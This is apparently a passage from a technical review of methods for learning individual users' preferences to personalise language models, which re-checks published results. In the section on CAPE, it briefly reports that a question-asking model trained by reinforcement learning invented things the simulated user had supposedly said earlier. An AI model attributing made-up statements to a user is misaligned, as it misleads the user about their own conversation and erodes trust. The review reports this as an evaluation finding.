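### Letting people decline to choose

If people can abstain, the share who do gives α directly. The share choosing A minus the share choosing B still gives μ. Abstentions do not reveal τ, because neither wavering nor firm people abstain in this model. Asking each person twice, with the option to abstain, determines all three numbers and shows whether the same people tend to abstain each time.

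Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data generated from their own proofs. They simulated questions for each of the three actions, with the same distribution of vote shares for each action. A rule that used only single votes did little better than chance. Adding repeated answers allowed it to identify the questions that needed personalisation, and adding abstentions allowed it to identify those that needed richer feedback. It reliably recovered all three actions only when it used both. The simulation confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show that real people answer this way.

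Forced votes can be badly misleading if undecided people do not choose as if by tossing a fair coin. Suppose 60 per cent of people are undecided and always click the longer response, A, while 10 per cent favour A and 30 per cent favour B. A wins 70 per cent of the forced vote, even though people with a preference favour B by 3 to 1. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if nobody knows how undecided people choose, forced votes do not determine even which response people prefer on average. Repeating the question does not solve this problem, because someone who always clicks the longer response when undecided gives the same answers as someone who firmly prefers it. Showing the responses in random order cancels a habit of clicking the first one, but not a habit of clicking the longer one.

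People sometimes decline to choose when they can, and Arena gets many votes for "tie" and "both are bad". These are different judgements, because a person who thinks both responses are bad may still find one worse. If such answers are merged into one category, we can count them but can't tell how many were ties, refusals or pairs that people could not compare.

### Conflict and indifference

A person may be unable to choose between options A and B because nothing important is at stake or because too much is. Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish these cases in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They assume that a person has several priorities with different weights, and they add up the evidence for each option separately. The person is indifferent if the two sums together are below a threshold, and in conflict if their total is large but the difference between them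 is a small fraction of it.

Suppose a person's weighted evidence is 0.30 for A and 0.28 for B on one question, and 0.02 for A and 0.01 for B on another. If both thresholds are 0.25, she is in conflict over the first question and indifferent about the second. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two amounts, so it gives A and B nearly equal probabilities on both questions.

Flanigan and Si also looked for signs of indecision in 20 interviews from an earlier study, in which each participant talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen participants hedged, went back and forth or otherwise showed difficulty at least once, and eight did so on at least two of the three choices.

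A simulation measured the effect of forcing undecided people to answer. Each simulated person had five priorities whose weights added up to 1, and a Bradley–Terry model estimated those weights from adaptively chosen questions. When undecided, the simulated people chose at random, followed their most important priority or picked the option most similar to themselves. Errors in the estimated weights reached 14 to 24 per cent of the maximum possible. Decisions based on those estimates lost only 0.5 to 2.6 per cent of the available utility on average, but 17 to 39 per cent in the worst case.

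The simulated people could then report that they were undecided. These results are for thresholds of 0.4:

| Type of answer | Total error in weights after 100 questions (maximum 2) | Average utility lost after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Indecision allowed and used | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Forced choice, with ideal Bradley–Terry answers | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Indecision allowed but discarded | 0.34 | 1.8% |

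A report of indecision helps because it places a person close to the boundary between preferring one option and preferring the other. In the earlier choice between a 0.5 advantage on accuracy and a 0.5 advantage on brevity, a consistent forced answer halves the range of possible weights on accuracy. With a conflict threshold of 0.25, a report of indecision places that weight between 0.375 and 0.625, a quarter of the original range.

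The simulated gains are probably larger than real ones. The simulated people reported indifference without error, and the learner was given the form of the rule they used to decide whether to report conflict. It did not need the thresholds, since a version that learned them did almost as well. A single button for both kinds of indecision worked about as well as two. But Flanigan and Si warn that real people may overuse such a button to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the gains may be smaller when the system does not choose its questions adaptively. When the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about most questions, ideal forced answers worked better.

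Some priorities cannot be learned from forced comparisons of single decisions. Flanigan and Si consider two items that a rule must allocate between Ann and Bob. Someone who mainly wants an equal split has no reason to prefer either recipient for the first item, because the right choice depends on who gets the second. If she also slightly prefers Ann, who is a relative, every answer will favour Ann, and a rule learned from her answers will give Ann both items. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such comparisons can reveal how much weight she puts on equality.

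The same difficulty could arise with a chatbot user who wants variety in a week of recipes. She could reveal this preference by choosing between two weekly menus, but not by choosing between two dinners. Flanigan and Si suggest, but have not tested, asking people to state their priorities in words and then using comparisons to estimate the weights.

### Choosing among three responses

Changing the number of options can reveal differences between people without asking anyone twice. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies how to learn the distribution of weights in a population where each person has a linear utility with her own weights. It shows that one pairwise comparison from each person is not enough, even with infinitely many people.

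The proof relies on the cancellation in an earlier example, where equal numbers of people with opposite tastes split every vote evenly. Single votes therefore depend only on how much more common each taste is than its opposite. If 60 per cent of people like long responses and 40 per cent dislike them equally strongly, the votes look the same as if 20 per cent liked them and 80 per cent did not care.

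A choice among three responses can distinguish a population evenly divided over length from one that doesn't care about it. Suppose people see a short, a medium and a long response, with a utility gap of 1 between neighbours. In the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing a response is proportional to e raised to its utility. Someone who likes length chooses the long response 67 per cent of the time, the medium one 24 per cent and the short one 9 per cent. For someone who dislikes length, the figures for long and short swap. The medium response therefore gets 24 per cent of the choices in an evenly divided population, compared with 33 per cent if nobody cared about length.

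The shape of the logistic curve explains the difference. At 50 per cent the curve has no bend, so small tastes in opposite directions cancel exactly. With three equally good options, each has a 33 per cent chance, and at that point the curve does bend. The choices then depend on the average squared weight as well as the average weight. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from econometrics which shows that choices among three or more options can identify the whole distribution. People need only name their favourite, not rank all three. The theorem has four main conditions:

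- Choices follow the extended Bradley–Terry model, with a utility that is linear in known features.
- Extreme weights are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution.
- The features of the responses vary freely over some range around zero.
- People's weights are unrelated to the prompts and responses they see.

Chat logs can violate the last condition because users write their own prompts. The third condition is hard to meet when a text has thousands of features, because a developer cannot easily vary each one freely. The theorem also assumes an unlimited number of people and does not give a sample size.

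The paper's subtitle, *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, claims too much. Chidambaram and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2026 conference version that binary comparisons are insufficient with "finite user data and infinite users", but their proof covers only one comparison per person. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that two comparisons from each person can identify the whole distribution when the questions point in random directions.

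Two comparisons per person can also require fewer people than a three-way ranking. In the example about length, telling a divided population from an indifferent one with 5 per cent error either way takes about 280 people if each names their favourite of three responses. It takes about 80 if each person ranks all three, because the medium response comes second 51 per cent of the time in the divided population and 33 per cent in the indifferent one. It takes about 30 if each person compares a long response with a short one twice, using different texts.

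### Finding hidden types

To estimate hidden types in practice, Chidambaram and colleagues combine DPO with expectation–maximisation, a standard method for data from a mixture of unknown groups. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, does not need to know anyone's type:

1. Make r copies of a language model, one for each supposed type, and assume that the types are equally common.
2. For each person, calculate the probability of belonging to each type, based on how well that type's model predicts the person's choices and how common the type is.
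3. Update the type shares by averaging these probabilities over people.
4. Retrain each model with DPO on everyone's answers, weighting each person by their probability of belonging to that type.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Suppose two types are equally common, and a person makes a choice that has a 70 per cent chance under the first type's model and a 40 per cent chance under the second's. The probability that the person belongs to the first type is then 64 per cent. Five such choices raise it to 94 per cent. With only one answer per person, the algorithm has to learn from very uncertain assignments of people to types.

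Chidambaram and colleagues tested that case with simulated users who each had one of three personalities. The second personality was the exact opposite of the first. Each user answered once, choosing the phrase that suited them best from either two or three options. The table shows accuracy for each personality and an average weighted by how common the personalities were.

| Training method | First (30%) | Opposite of first (30%) | Third (40%) | Weighted average |
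|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% | 58.0% |
| EM-DPO, two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% | 58.0% |
| EM-DPO, three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Known types and much more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% |

When each choice was between two phrases, looking for types brought no overall improvement, as the theory would suggest for opposite personalities. With three phrases, accuracy rose for the two opposed personalities but fell for the third. Part of the 2.4-point gain may reflect that a choice among three phrases carries more information than a choice between two. The scores also use the trained model that best suits each personality, so they exclude errors in assigning a model to a new user.

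A second experiment used real opinion polls to simulate 1,500 people from four countries, with 32 two-way choices each. EM-DPO's average accuracy, weighted by the countries' shares, was 74.2 per cent, compared with 73.9 per cent for a single model. Training on the true countries reached 74.8 per cent, so there was little to gain from finding the groups.

### What a third option costs

A three-way choice has a modest advantage over a pairwise comparison for learning about one person. It can test two feature differences at once, so with 50 features, ten three-way choices leave at least 30 directions untested, compared with at least 40 for ten pairs. But each three-way choice requires reading a third response. Someone willing to read 30 responses could make ten three-way choices or 15 pairwise comparisons. The three-way choices would test up to 20 directions instead of 15, and could separate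 at most 59,049 kinds of people instead of 32,768, a smaller gain than one more yes-or-no answer could add.

A full ranking of three reveals more, consistent with the savings that Negahban and colleagues prove for longer rankings. Ten such rankings have about 60 million possible outcomes, though they still test at most 20 directions. They require more judgement, since ordering three responses can take three pairwise decisions. If people tire and order the last two carelessly, the extra information will be less reliable than the model assumes.

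## Personalised reward models trained on a few comparisons

Researchers who personalise language models mostly still use pairwise comparisons, and compensate for having few answers from each person by assuming something about how people resemble one another. They first train a reward model on many people's answers, then adjust a small part of it for each new user. The methods differ in which part they adjust, so they also differ in which kinds of user they can serve after five or ten answers.

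### Shared reward features

To use shared factors with a chatbot, a system has to calculate each new response's r scores from its text. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, do this as follows:

1. Take a language model that someone has already trained to score responses, and remove its last layer. What remains turns each request and response into a list of d numbers.
2. Add a layer that combines these numbers into r scores, called base reward functions. Give each person r weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. Her reward for a response is the weighted sum of its scores.
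3. Fit the new layer and everyone's weights together to the recorded choices, using the Bradley–Terry model. Each person has the same total influence on the fit, however many answers she gave.
4. When a new user arrives, freeze the layer and fit only her weights to her own comparisons.

Suppose there are two base functions. Response A scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second, and response B scores 0 and 1. If a user gives the first function weight a and the second weight 1 − a, her utility gap between A and B is 2a − (1 − a), or 3a − 1. If her answer is consistent with her utilities, it shows whether a is above or below one third. The model makes up for the missing answers by assuming that every new user's preferences are a blend of the base functions, so it cannot represent someone who dislikes everything those functions reward.

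*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, a method that uses the same structure but allows negative weights and penalises large ones. PReF needs several people's answers to the same pairs. These answers form a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair, and a standard decomposition of the table gives a first guess at the base functions and weights. Starting from random numbers instead made the results vary much more between training runs.

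PReF also chooses which questions to ask each user. After each answer, it updates the Fisher information matrix for the user's r weights, finds the direction in which the matrix has the least information, and has a language model write two responses that differ in that direction. Such a pair is easier to write with a handful of scores than with thousands of features. In one test, 15 questions chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones.

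For their main test, Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model simulate 84 users. Each user cared about two of seven qualities, such as length, and wanted either more or less of each. The researchers trained on some users and tested on others, with a language model judging whether each test user would prefer the personalised response to the original one. PAL in the table is the prototype method of Chen, Rege and colleagues. VPL (variational preference learning) uses a network that compresses a user's past choices into a short list of numbers.

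| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

These are win rates, although the paper's text describes the same comparison as one of prediction accuracy. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement. PReF's win rate was more than 25 per cent higher than a single reward model's for all users. A separate model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF.

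A second test used PRISM, whose participants had each described in words how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Responses that followed those descriptions beat the unpersonalised response in 61.9 per cent of comparisons. PReF's responses won 76.7 per cent after five answers and 80.2 per cent after ten. But hardly any two people in PRISM judged the same responses, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play the participants until each prompt had 50 judgements, which means about 49 in every 50 judgements were simulated.

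### What simulated users build in

The 84 simulated users have the structure that PReF assumes. Their answers depend on seven qualities, so about seven shared dimensions are enough to describe everyone, and a "new" user is a new combination of traits already present in the training users. With only 84 users, seven consistent answers could in principle tell them all apart. The experiment shows that PReF can find a person's weights when shared features exist, but it does not test whether real preferences have such features. A harder version would train on users who don't care about one of the qualities, then test on users who do.

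Simulated users can also give one method an advantage. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) compares several methods on PersonalLLM, a benchmark whose simulated users are weighted mixtures of existing reward models. These users too satisfy the low-rank assumption by construction. The first row is a single Bradley–Terry reward model for everyone, and the last is the paper's own method, variational reward factorisation.

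| Method | Very diverse users, seen in training | Very diverse users, new | Nearly uniform users, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 90.3% | 90.5% | 94.6% |
| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% | 91.5% |
| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% | 92.8% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% | 92.5% |
| PReF | 94.4% | 81.1% | 90.4% |
| Variational reward factorisation | 95.6% | 95.1% | 96.4% |

A single model predicts over 90 per cent of new users' choices even in the most diverse population, so these users agree about most pairs. Personalisation can therefore improve predictions for only about one choice in ten, and the four older methods lose more accuracy on the other choices than they gain on these. PReF does well for users it was trained on but badly for new users, either because its base functions fit the training users too closely or because it estimates new users' weights poorly.

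The ranking of the methods also changes between the benchmarks. PReF beats PAL by more than 20 points on the 84 users and loses to it by 8 points on new PersonalLLM users. In both cases, the researchers who ran the comparison had proposed the winning method. Results like these are weak evidence about which method would work best for real people.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using base functions learned entirely from the 84 simulated users. Each volunteer first answered 15 comparisons, from which the system learned their weights. They then chose 15 times between an ordinary GPT-4o response and a version rewritten to suit them, without knowing that the task had changed. They preferred the rewritten version 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 57 to 77 per cent. That interval is about twice as wide as it would be if the 420 choices were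 independent, which suggests that the benefit varied considerably between people.

The volunteers' results are better evidence than the simulations, because the simulated preferences were constructed from seven qualities. They don't show how much of the improvement came from personalisation, though, since the rewriting may have made responses better in ways that almost everyone likes. Offering each volunteer a response rewritten with someone else's weights would separate the two effects.

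### Learning where to start

The training procedure in LoRe looks for base functions that suit people whose weights it is fitting at the same time. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, instead train for the moment when a newcomer arrives with only a few answers. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, again gives each person a weight for each base function, but it also learns the weights from which everyone starts:

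1. Give every user the same starting weights, w₀.
2. For each training user, adjust the weights slightly to fit a small part of that user's comparisons.
3. Check how well the adjusted weights predict the rest of the user's comparisons.
4. Change w₀ and the base functions so that predictions made after the adjustment improve. Give extra influence to users whose choices remain hard to predict.

A newcomer needs only the second step. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one ordinary gradient step gives

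w = w₀ + α Σⱼ (1 − pⱼ) Δⱼ,

where Δⱼ is the chosen response's scores minus the rejected one's in comparison j, pⱼ is the probability that the starting weights gave to that choice, and α is the step size. Choices that the starting weights already predicted with confidence barely change anything, while surprising choices move the weights more.

The starting weights act as a prior, since a person's weights stay at w₀ with no answers and near it with only a few. The method assumes that most people's weights lie close to a common point. This keeps five noisy answers from changing the weights too much, but it also keeps an unusual person's weights close to the average.

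### Reading past choices as context

Another approach adjusts no weights. It feeds the user's past comparisons and the new pair into a network that predicts the next choice. VPL does this with its compressed summary. Group preference optimisation (GPO) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which can use each earlier comparison when making its prediction. SynthesizeMe, by Ryan and colleagues, uses a language model to write a description of the user from her choices, then judges new responses with that description. Cai and colleagues describe few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), which combines meta-learning with DPO to train the language model itself to adapt its responses.

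The first two methods need many training users, each with several answers. During training, the network takes some of a user's choices as input and learns to predict the others. If most training users who twice chose the shorter response did so again, the network will predict the same for a new user who made the same two choices. With enough data, its prediction approaches the average behaviour of all training users who would have given the same answers. This assumes that the new user comes from the same population as the training users. The design doesn't limit preferences to r dimensions, but a network trained on a few hundred people can learn only the patterns those people show.

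On the 84 simulated users, VPL matched PReF after five answers but stopped improving after ten. Shenfeld and colleagues think this is because models that read a user's choices as context make poor use of longer records. Another possible explanation is that VPL summarises each record in only a few numbers, which can't hold the extra information.

### Results with real annotators

Cai and colleagues tested all these approaches except PReF and FSPO on choices by real people. They used data from 1,287 PRISM participants, who averaged six conversations each, and from 40 paid annotators, who had each compared about 3,750 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. In both datasets, half of the people served as new users.

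For PRISM, half of each new user's data was available for adaptation. For Reddit, each new user supplied 50 comparisons, and the researchers varied the number from each training user between 100 and 150. The table gives accuracy for new users, averaged over 20 random splits of the users.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 per training user | Reddit, 150 per training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
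| One model for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe, prompts only | 63.4% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| SynthesizeMe, with training | 64.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |

On PRISM, training one shared model on other people's choices improved accuracy by 4.7 points. The best personalised method added another 0.7, and most of the others added nothing or made predictions worse. On Reddit, methods that take past choices as input gained at most 0.4 points for new users, although Cai and colleagues write that these methods achieve "clear gains" there. LoRe did better, gaining 0.6 to 0.8 points over the shared model. The Reddit annotators had each given 50 answers, several times as many as most chatbot users do.

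Meta Reward Modeling was ahead in every column, by 0.7 to 1.3 points over the shared model. Cai and colleagues also report a version that scores up to 65.2 per cent on PRISM and 69.8 per cent on Reddit, and their claim of statistical significance is for this version. That version uses features from a newer reward model, which most of the competing methods did not have, so the table above gives the version with the older features.

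Even the smaller gain may have little to do with what the system learned about individuals. On PRISM, the system updated each newcomer's weights only once, with a step size of 0.001. If the starting weights are equal and the chosen response scores one unit better on one base function and one unit worse on the other, that update raises the predicted chance of the same choice by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The real base functions may produce much larger differences, and Cai and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as new users supplied more examples. But the training procedure could also have improved the shared model. Updating each newcomer's weights on another person's examples instead of their own would show which explanation is right.

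In the same study, removing the learned starting point lowered accuracy on PRISM from 64.9 to 63.1 per cent, below the shared model and level with LoRe. This fits the theory, because a good starting guess matters more than a flexible model when each person has given only a few answers. Using two base functions instead of one helped slightly, and adding more made no difference. Perhaps these annotators differed in only one or two ways that the features could express, but it is equally possible that the data were too sparse to reveal other differences.

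Cai and colleagues varied the number of examples from new users, and all the methods improved with more. GPO and VPL did relatively well with few examples, while LoRe improved noticeably only with more. The opposite happened with simulated users, where VPL was the method that stopped improving and weights for each user improved results quickly.

#### Are some users harder to predict?

Cai and colleagues also measured accuracy for the users each method served worst. With Meta Reward Modeling, average accuracy was 37.9 per cent for the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users, 43.9 per cent for the worst fifth and 53.2 per cent for the worst half. They interpret such users as having unique or inconsistent preferences, and their method gives these users extra influence in training.

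Chance alone would produce almost the same figures. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, which leaves roughly ten for testing. If the system predicted every user's choices with 65 per cent accuracy and each user had ten test comparisons, the worst tenth of users would average 37 per cent, the worst fifth 44 per cent and the worst half 53 per cent. The actual number of test comparisons varied from person to person, so the match is only approximate. Some users' choices may well be much harder to predict than others', but tests this short can't identify those users.

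The extra influence raised accuracy by 0.7 points for the worst tenth and by 0.4 points overall, so there is little sign that it helped a distinct group.

#### How high could accuracy go?

People answer inconsistently, which limits the accuracy of every method, so small gains do not necessarily mean that personalisation has failed. If every test pair had a utility gap of 1, a system that knew each person's utilities exactly would still predict only 73 per cent of their answers. Simulated users can be far more consistent, which is one reason accuracy reaches 95 per cent on PersonalLLM but only 65 per cent on PRISM. Asking some annotators the same question twice would show how far accuracy on PRISM could rise above 65 per cent. Without this information, we cannot tell whether a gain of 0.7 points is a small part of the possible improvement or most of it.

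The new users in these tests also came from the same pool as the training users, because the researchers split each dataset at random. The results therefore show how well the system works for new individuals, but not for kinds of people absent from the training data. A harder test would hold out everyone from one country, or everyone who cares about a particular quality. The trial with 28 volunteers comes closest to this, because its training users were simulated.

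### Asking about qualities instead of responses

A system can also ask users directly what they want. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies CAPE, a method that asks how much the user cares about a quality such as humour or formal definitions. The user answers on a scale from 1 to 5 or reports no preference. Five answers have 7,776 possible outcomes, compared with 32 for five pairwise comparisons, so the counting bound is much less restrictive.

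The difficulty is choosing what to ask. In the CAPE experiments, each task has 15 relevant qualities, and a user typically cares about two to four of them. If a user cares about three, five questions chosen at random would find only one. CAPE therefore relies on a belief model, which describes how preferences for different qualities go together. The model is trained on the complete profiles of earlier users and needs no further training for new users.

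Bose, Li and colleagues describe two versions. In one, each person belongs to one of several hidden types, and every answer changes the probability of each type. The other, which they used in the main experiments, is a linear regression for each quality. It uses the answers so far to predict what the user would say about qualities the system has not mentioned, and how uncertain each prediction is.

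CAPE can next ask about the quality whose answer is most uncertain, or the one whose answer would most reduce uncertainty about everything else. These can be different qualities. Suppose users belong to two equally common types, and 90 per cent of the first type and 10 per cent of the second want humour, while half of each type want citations. Before any questions, both answers are equally uncertain. But an answer about humour makes one type nine times as likely as the other, while an answer about citations leaves them equally likely. It is therefore better to ask about humour, because the answer also helps predict other preferences on which the types differ.

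The experiments used medical, mathematical, social and common-sense questions from the PrefDisco benchmark, with language models playing the users. After five questions, GPT-4.1 wrote an answer to suit the predicted profile and also judged how well the answer suited the true profile. In the table, a generic answer scores 0 and an answer written with full knowledge of the profile scores 100.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social | Common sense |
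|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Questioning learned by trial and error | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

The paper's main comparison is between CAPE, which averaged 80.8, and a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions, which averaged 68.5. But a system that asked nothing and assumed everyone had average preferences would score 75.5. CAPE's five questions therefore added about 5 points, and most of its score came from knowing the population. Bose, Li and colleagues also report that the language model needed 2.5 to over 15 times as many questions to match CAPE. These ratios are weak evidence of the value of good questions, because on three of the four subjects the language model did worse after five questions than the average profile did after none.

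A fairer test of question selection keeps the belief model but picks questions at random. After five questions, this version closed 21 per cent of the gap between the average profile and full knowledge, while the adaptive version closed 24 per cent. The random version needed six questions to do as well as the adaptive version did with five. Without the learned correlations, scores stayed close to the population average however many questions the system asked. The system fills in missing answers by assuming that new users' preferences are correlated in the same way as earlier users' were, and most of the improvement depends on this assumption.

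The setting makes that assumption more likely to hold. The researchers removed qualities that fewer than three users cared about, so the test contains few people with rare tastes. The simulated users also knew what they wanted and answered consistently. In a version with more talkative users, the system trained by reinforcement learning made up things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user accepted them, whereas a real person would probably object. Bose, Li and colleagues acknowledge that real users are noisier and less consistent, and that their evaluation does not test this.

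CAPE also needs complete profiles from earlier users, which a log of pairwise comparisons doesn't contain, so a developer would have to collect them in a separate survey. The survey could be small, because the belief model has only about 12,000 parameters across the four subjects, but people may not describe their preferences accurately when asked about qualities in the abstract.

### Skipping pairs whose order is already known

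The last design returns to pairwise comparisons but gives the system more information about each response. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to score responses for correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality. The user still answers only A or B. The method, MPG-DPO, assumes that these five scores capture what matters to her, which leaves five unknown weights instead of thousands.

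If a user answers consistently and her utility is linear, her past choices can determine some of her future ones. Suppose she accepts 0.2 less clarity in return for 0.1 more correctness and, between two equally correct responses, chooses the one that is clearer by 0.1. If we write each change as (correctness, clarity), her utility must rise with both (0.1, −0.2) and (0, 0.1), and so with any sum of positive multiples of them. Twice the first plus the second is (0.2, −0.3), so we can infer without asking that she would also accept 0.3 less clarity for 0.2 more correctness. But no such sum equals (0.1, −0.3), so her past choices don't determine whether she would accept that trade-off.

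The set of all changes that past choices imply is called the preference cone. It applies the rule behind Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm, which asks only about pairs that earlier answers leave unsettled. For each request, MPG-DPO works as follows:

1. Have the language model write eight responses.
2. Predict the five scores of each response from its text, with a margin of error learned from responses that it has already scored.
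3. Discard any response that another one beats under every set of weights consistent with the user's past choices, even after allowing for the margin of error.
4. From the rest, pick two responses about which the consistent weights disagree most strongly, and ask the user to choose.
5. Add her choice to the cone and train the language model on it.

Noise is a problem for this method, because people sometimes choose the response they value less. MPG-DPO ignores an answer only if every consistent set of weights contradicts it by more than a fixed margin. The method adds any other mistaken answer to the cone and treats it as fully reliable from then on, so it may discard responses the user would have liked.

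A question is wasted if it includes a response that another candidate beats according to the cone at the time. Zhang, Huang and colleagues prove that if every such response loses by at least a minimum margin, and the questions provide enough information about the responses that beat it, the number of wasted questions among T questions grows at most like (log T)². The share of wasted questions therefore goes to zero as T grows.

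The bound limits the number of questions wasted according to the learned cone, even if that cone is wrong. Zhang, Huang and colleagues note that recovering the user's true preferences requires further conditions. The theorem is also uninformative for small budgets. With the 768 text features of the encoder in their experiments, error-free scores, the largest possible margin and a coverage constant of 1, the bound exceeds the total number of questions, T, until T reaches about 44,000.

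The MPG-DPO experiments used language models in place of users and did not measure how accuracy changes with the number of answers per person. Each training batch contained 64 comparisons, almost as many as the median person answered for Community Alignment. In the test of personalisation, three language models each played a user, answering the questions and judging the results. On two collections of prompts, the model trained with MPG-DPO had win rates 0.6 to 1.6 points higher than one trained with ordinary DPO on newly generated pairs. For one simulated user, its advantage over the best competing method was 0.1 points on one collection and 0.2 on the other, well within the variation between training runs.

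The benefit also depends on how well the scores measure what the user cares about. When a stronger language model supplied the five scores, the win rate on one collection of prompts rose from 56.0 to 58.1 per cent. The model that simulated the user also wrote the scoring rules, so the five qualities probably matched the simulated user's preferences better than they would match most people's.

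## Choosing for people whose preferences are only partly known

An assistant has to respond to a user whether or not it has learned her preferences. Choosing a good response often takes much less information than learning her full ranking or a complete set of weights. If she values three candidate responses at 0.90, 0.88 and 0.20, a system that cannot tell the first two apart loses at most 0.02, as long as it avoids the third. The system should be judged by how much worse its choice is than the best one available.

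### One user and a strong starting guess

Suppose nine in ten users prefer concise answers and the rest prefer detailed ones. In each comparison, a user chooses the kind she prefers with probability 0.75, independently of her other choices. A user who prefers detail is therefore three times as likely to choose the detailed answer as one who prefers concision, so each detailed choice multiplies the odds that a user prefers detail by 3. The odds start at 1 to 9. After one, two and three detailed choices in a row, they are 3 to 9, 9 to 9 and 27 to 9, which are probabilities of 25, 50 and 75 per cent.

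If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the system should give her detailed answers only when her detailed choices outnumber her concise ones by at least three. The table shows how many users get the style they prefer if everyone answers the same number of questions.

| Questions | Users who prefer concise answers | Users who prefer detail | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
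| 3 | 98.4% | 42.2% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 63.3% | 94.9% |
| 9 | 99.0% | 83.4% | 97.4% |

The first question doesn't change which style the system picks, because a user who chooses the detailed response is still three times as likely to prefer concise ones. The system serves typical users almost perfectly from the start. Users who prefer detail don't benefit until their third choice, and after five choices more than a third of them still get the wrong style. Data from more people would not help them, because the system's initial estimate of how many people prefer each style is already exactly right.

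A system could ignore the starting guess and follow the majority of each user's answers. After three questions, this gives the right style to 84 per cent of users in each group, but lowers the overall figure from 93 to 84 per cent. Whether equal accuracy across the groups justifies that drop depends on how much one cares about the minority, which can't be calculated from the probabilities.

### When another question is worth its cost

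The value of a question is how much its answer is expected to improve the decision that follows. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an assistant built on a language model estimate this improvement and ask only when it outweighs the user's time and effort.

In the example, no single answer can change the system's initial choice, so it would never ask a question if it evaluated them one at a time rather than as a whole plan. Suppose it asks up to three questions but stops as soon as the user chooses a concise answer. Seventy per cent of users then answer only one question, and the average is 1.4 questions. The share of users who get the right style still rises from 90 to 92.8 per cent. If the system uses its chosen style for the next 100 responses, the average user gains 2.8 suitable responses. The plan is therefore worthwhile if answering a question bothers people less than getting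 two unsuitable responses.

Questions help most when earlier answers leave the right choice unclear. After two detailed choices, the system has a 50 per cent chance of choosing the right style, and a third answer raises this to 75 per cent whichever option the person picks.

The calculation also changes if one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a concise answer might leave out a warning, so that giving a concise answer to a user who wants detail does four times as much harm as making someone read too much. The system should then switch to detailed answers after a single detailed choice, because a 25 per cent chance of the larger harm outweighs a 75 per cent chance of the smaller one. If the smaller harm counts as 1, asking one question reduces the expected harm from 0.40 to about 0.33.

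*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that acting without asking may be best when the user can easily correct the assistant afterwards. For example, if an answer is too short, she may be able to get a longer one by clicking a button. An assistant that is about to send an email in her name has much more reason to ask.

### One choice for many people

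A language model that treats all users alike makes one choice for many people. Social choice theorists use distortion to measure how much limited information can worsen such a choice. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average outcome to the average outcome obtained. When outcomes are costs, they instead divide the average cost obtained by the lowest achievable one, so a distortion of 1 is optimal in both cases.

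In *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons*, Ebadian, Halpern and Micha (2024) study how low distortion can be when each of K people answers at most m questions about N items. They assume that people and items are points in an unknown space, that a person's cost is her distance from the chosen item, and that everyone answers consistently. They prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below N/m − 1 for any K.

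Suppose 1,000 people each answer five questions about 100 items. The proof then works as follows:

1. The 5,000 questions mention 10,000 items in total, counting repeats, so some item A appears in at most 100 of them. At least 900 people never compare A with anything.
2. The 100 people who might have compared A could all be at distance 1 from every item. Any answers they gave would fit this.
3. If the method chooses A, the other 900 people might be exactly where the other 99 items are, at distance 2 from A. The total cost of A is then 1,900, while any other item would have cost 100.
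4. If the method chooses another item, the 900 people might be exactly where A is, with everything else at distance 2. The costs are then reversed.

The ratio is 19 in both cases, which is 100/5 − 1.

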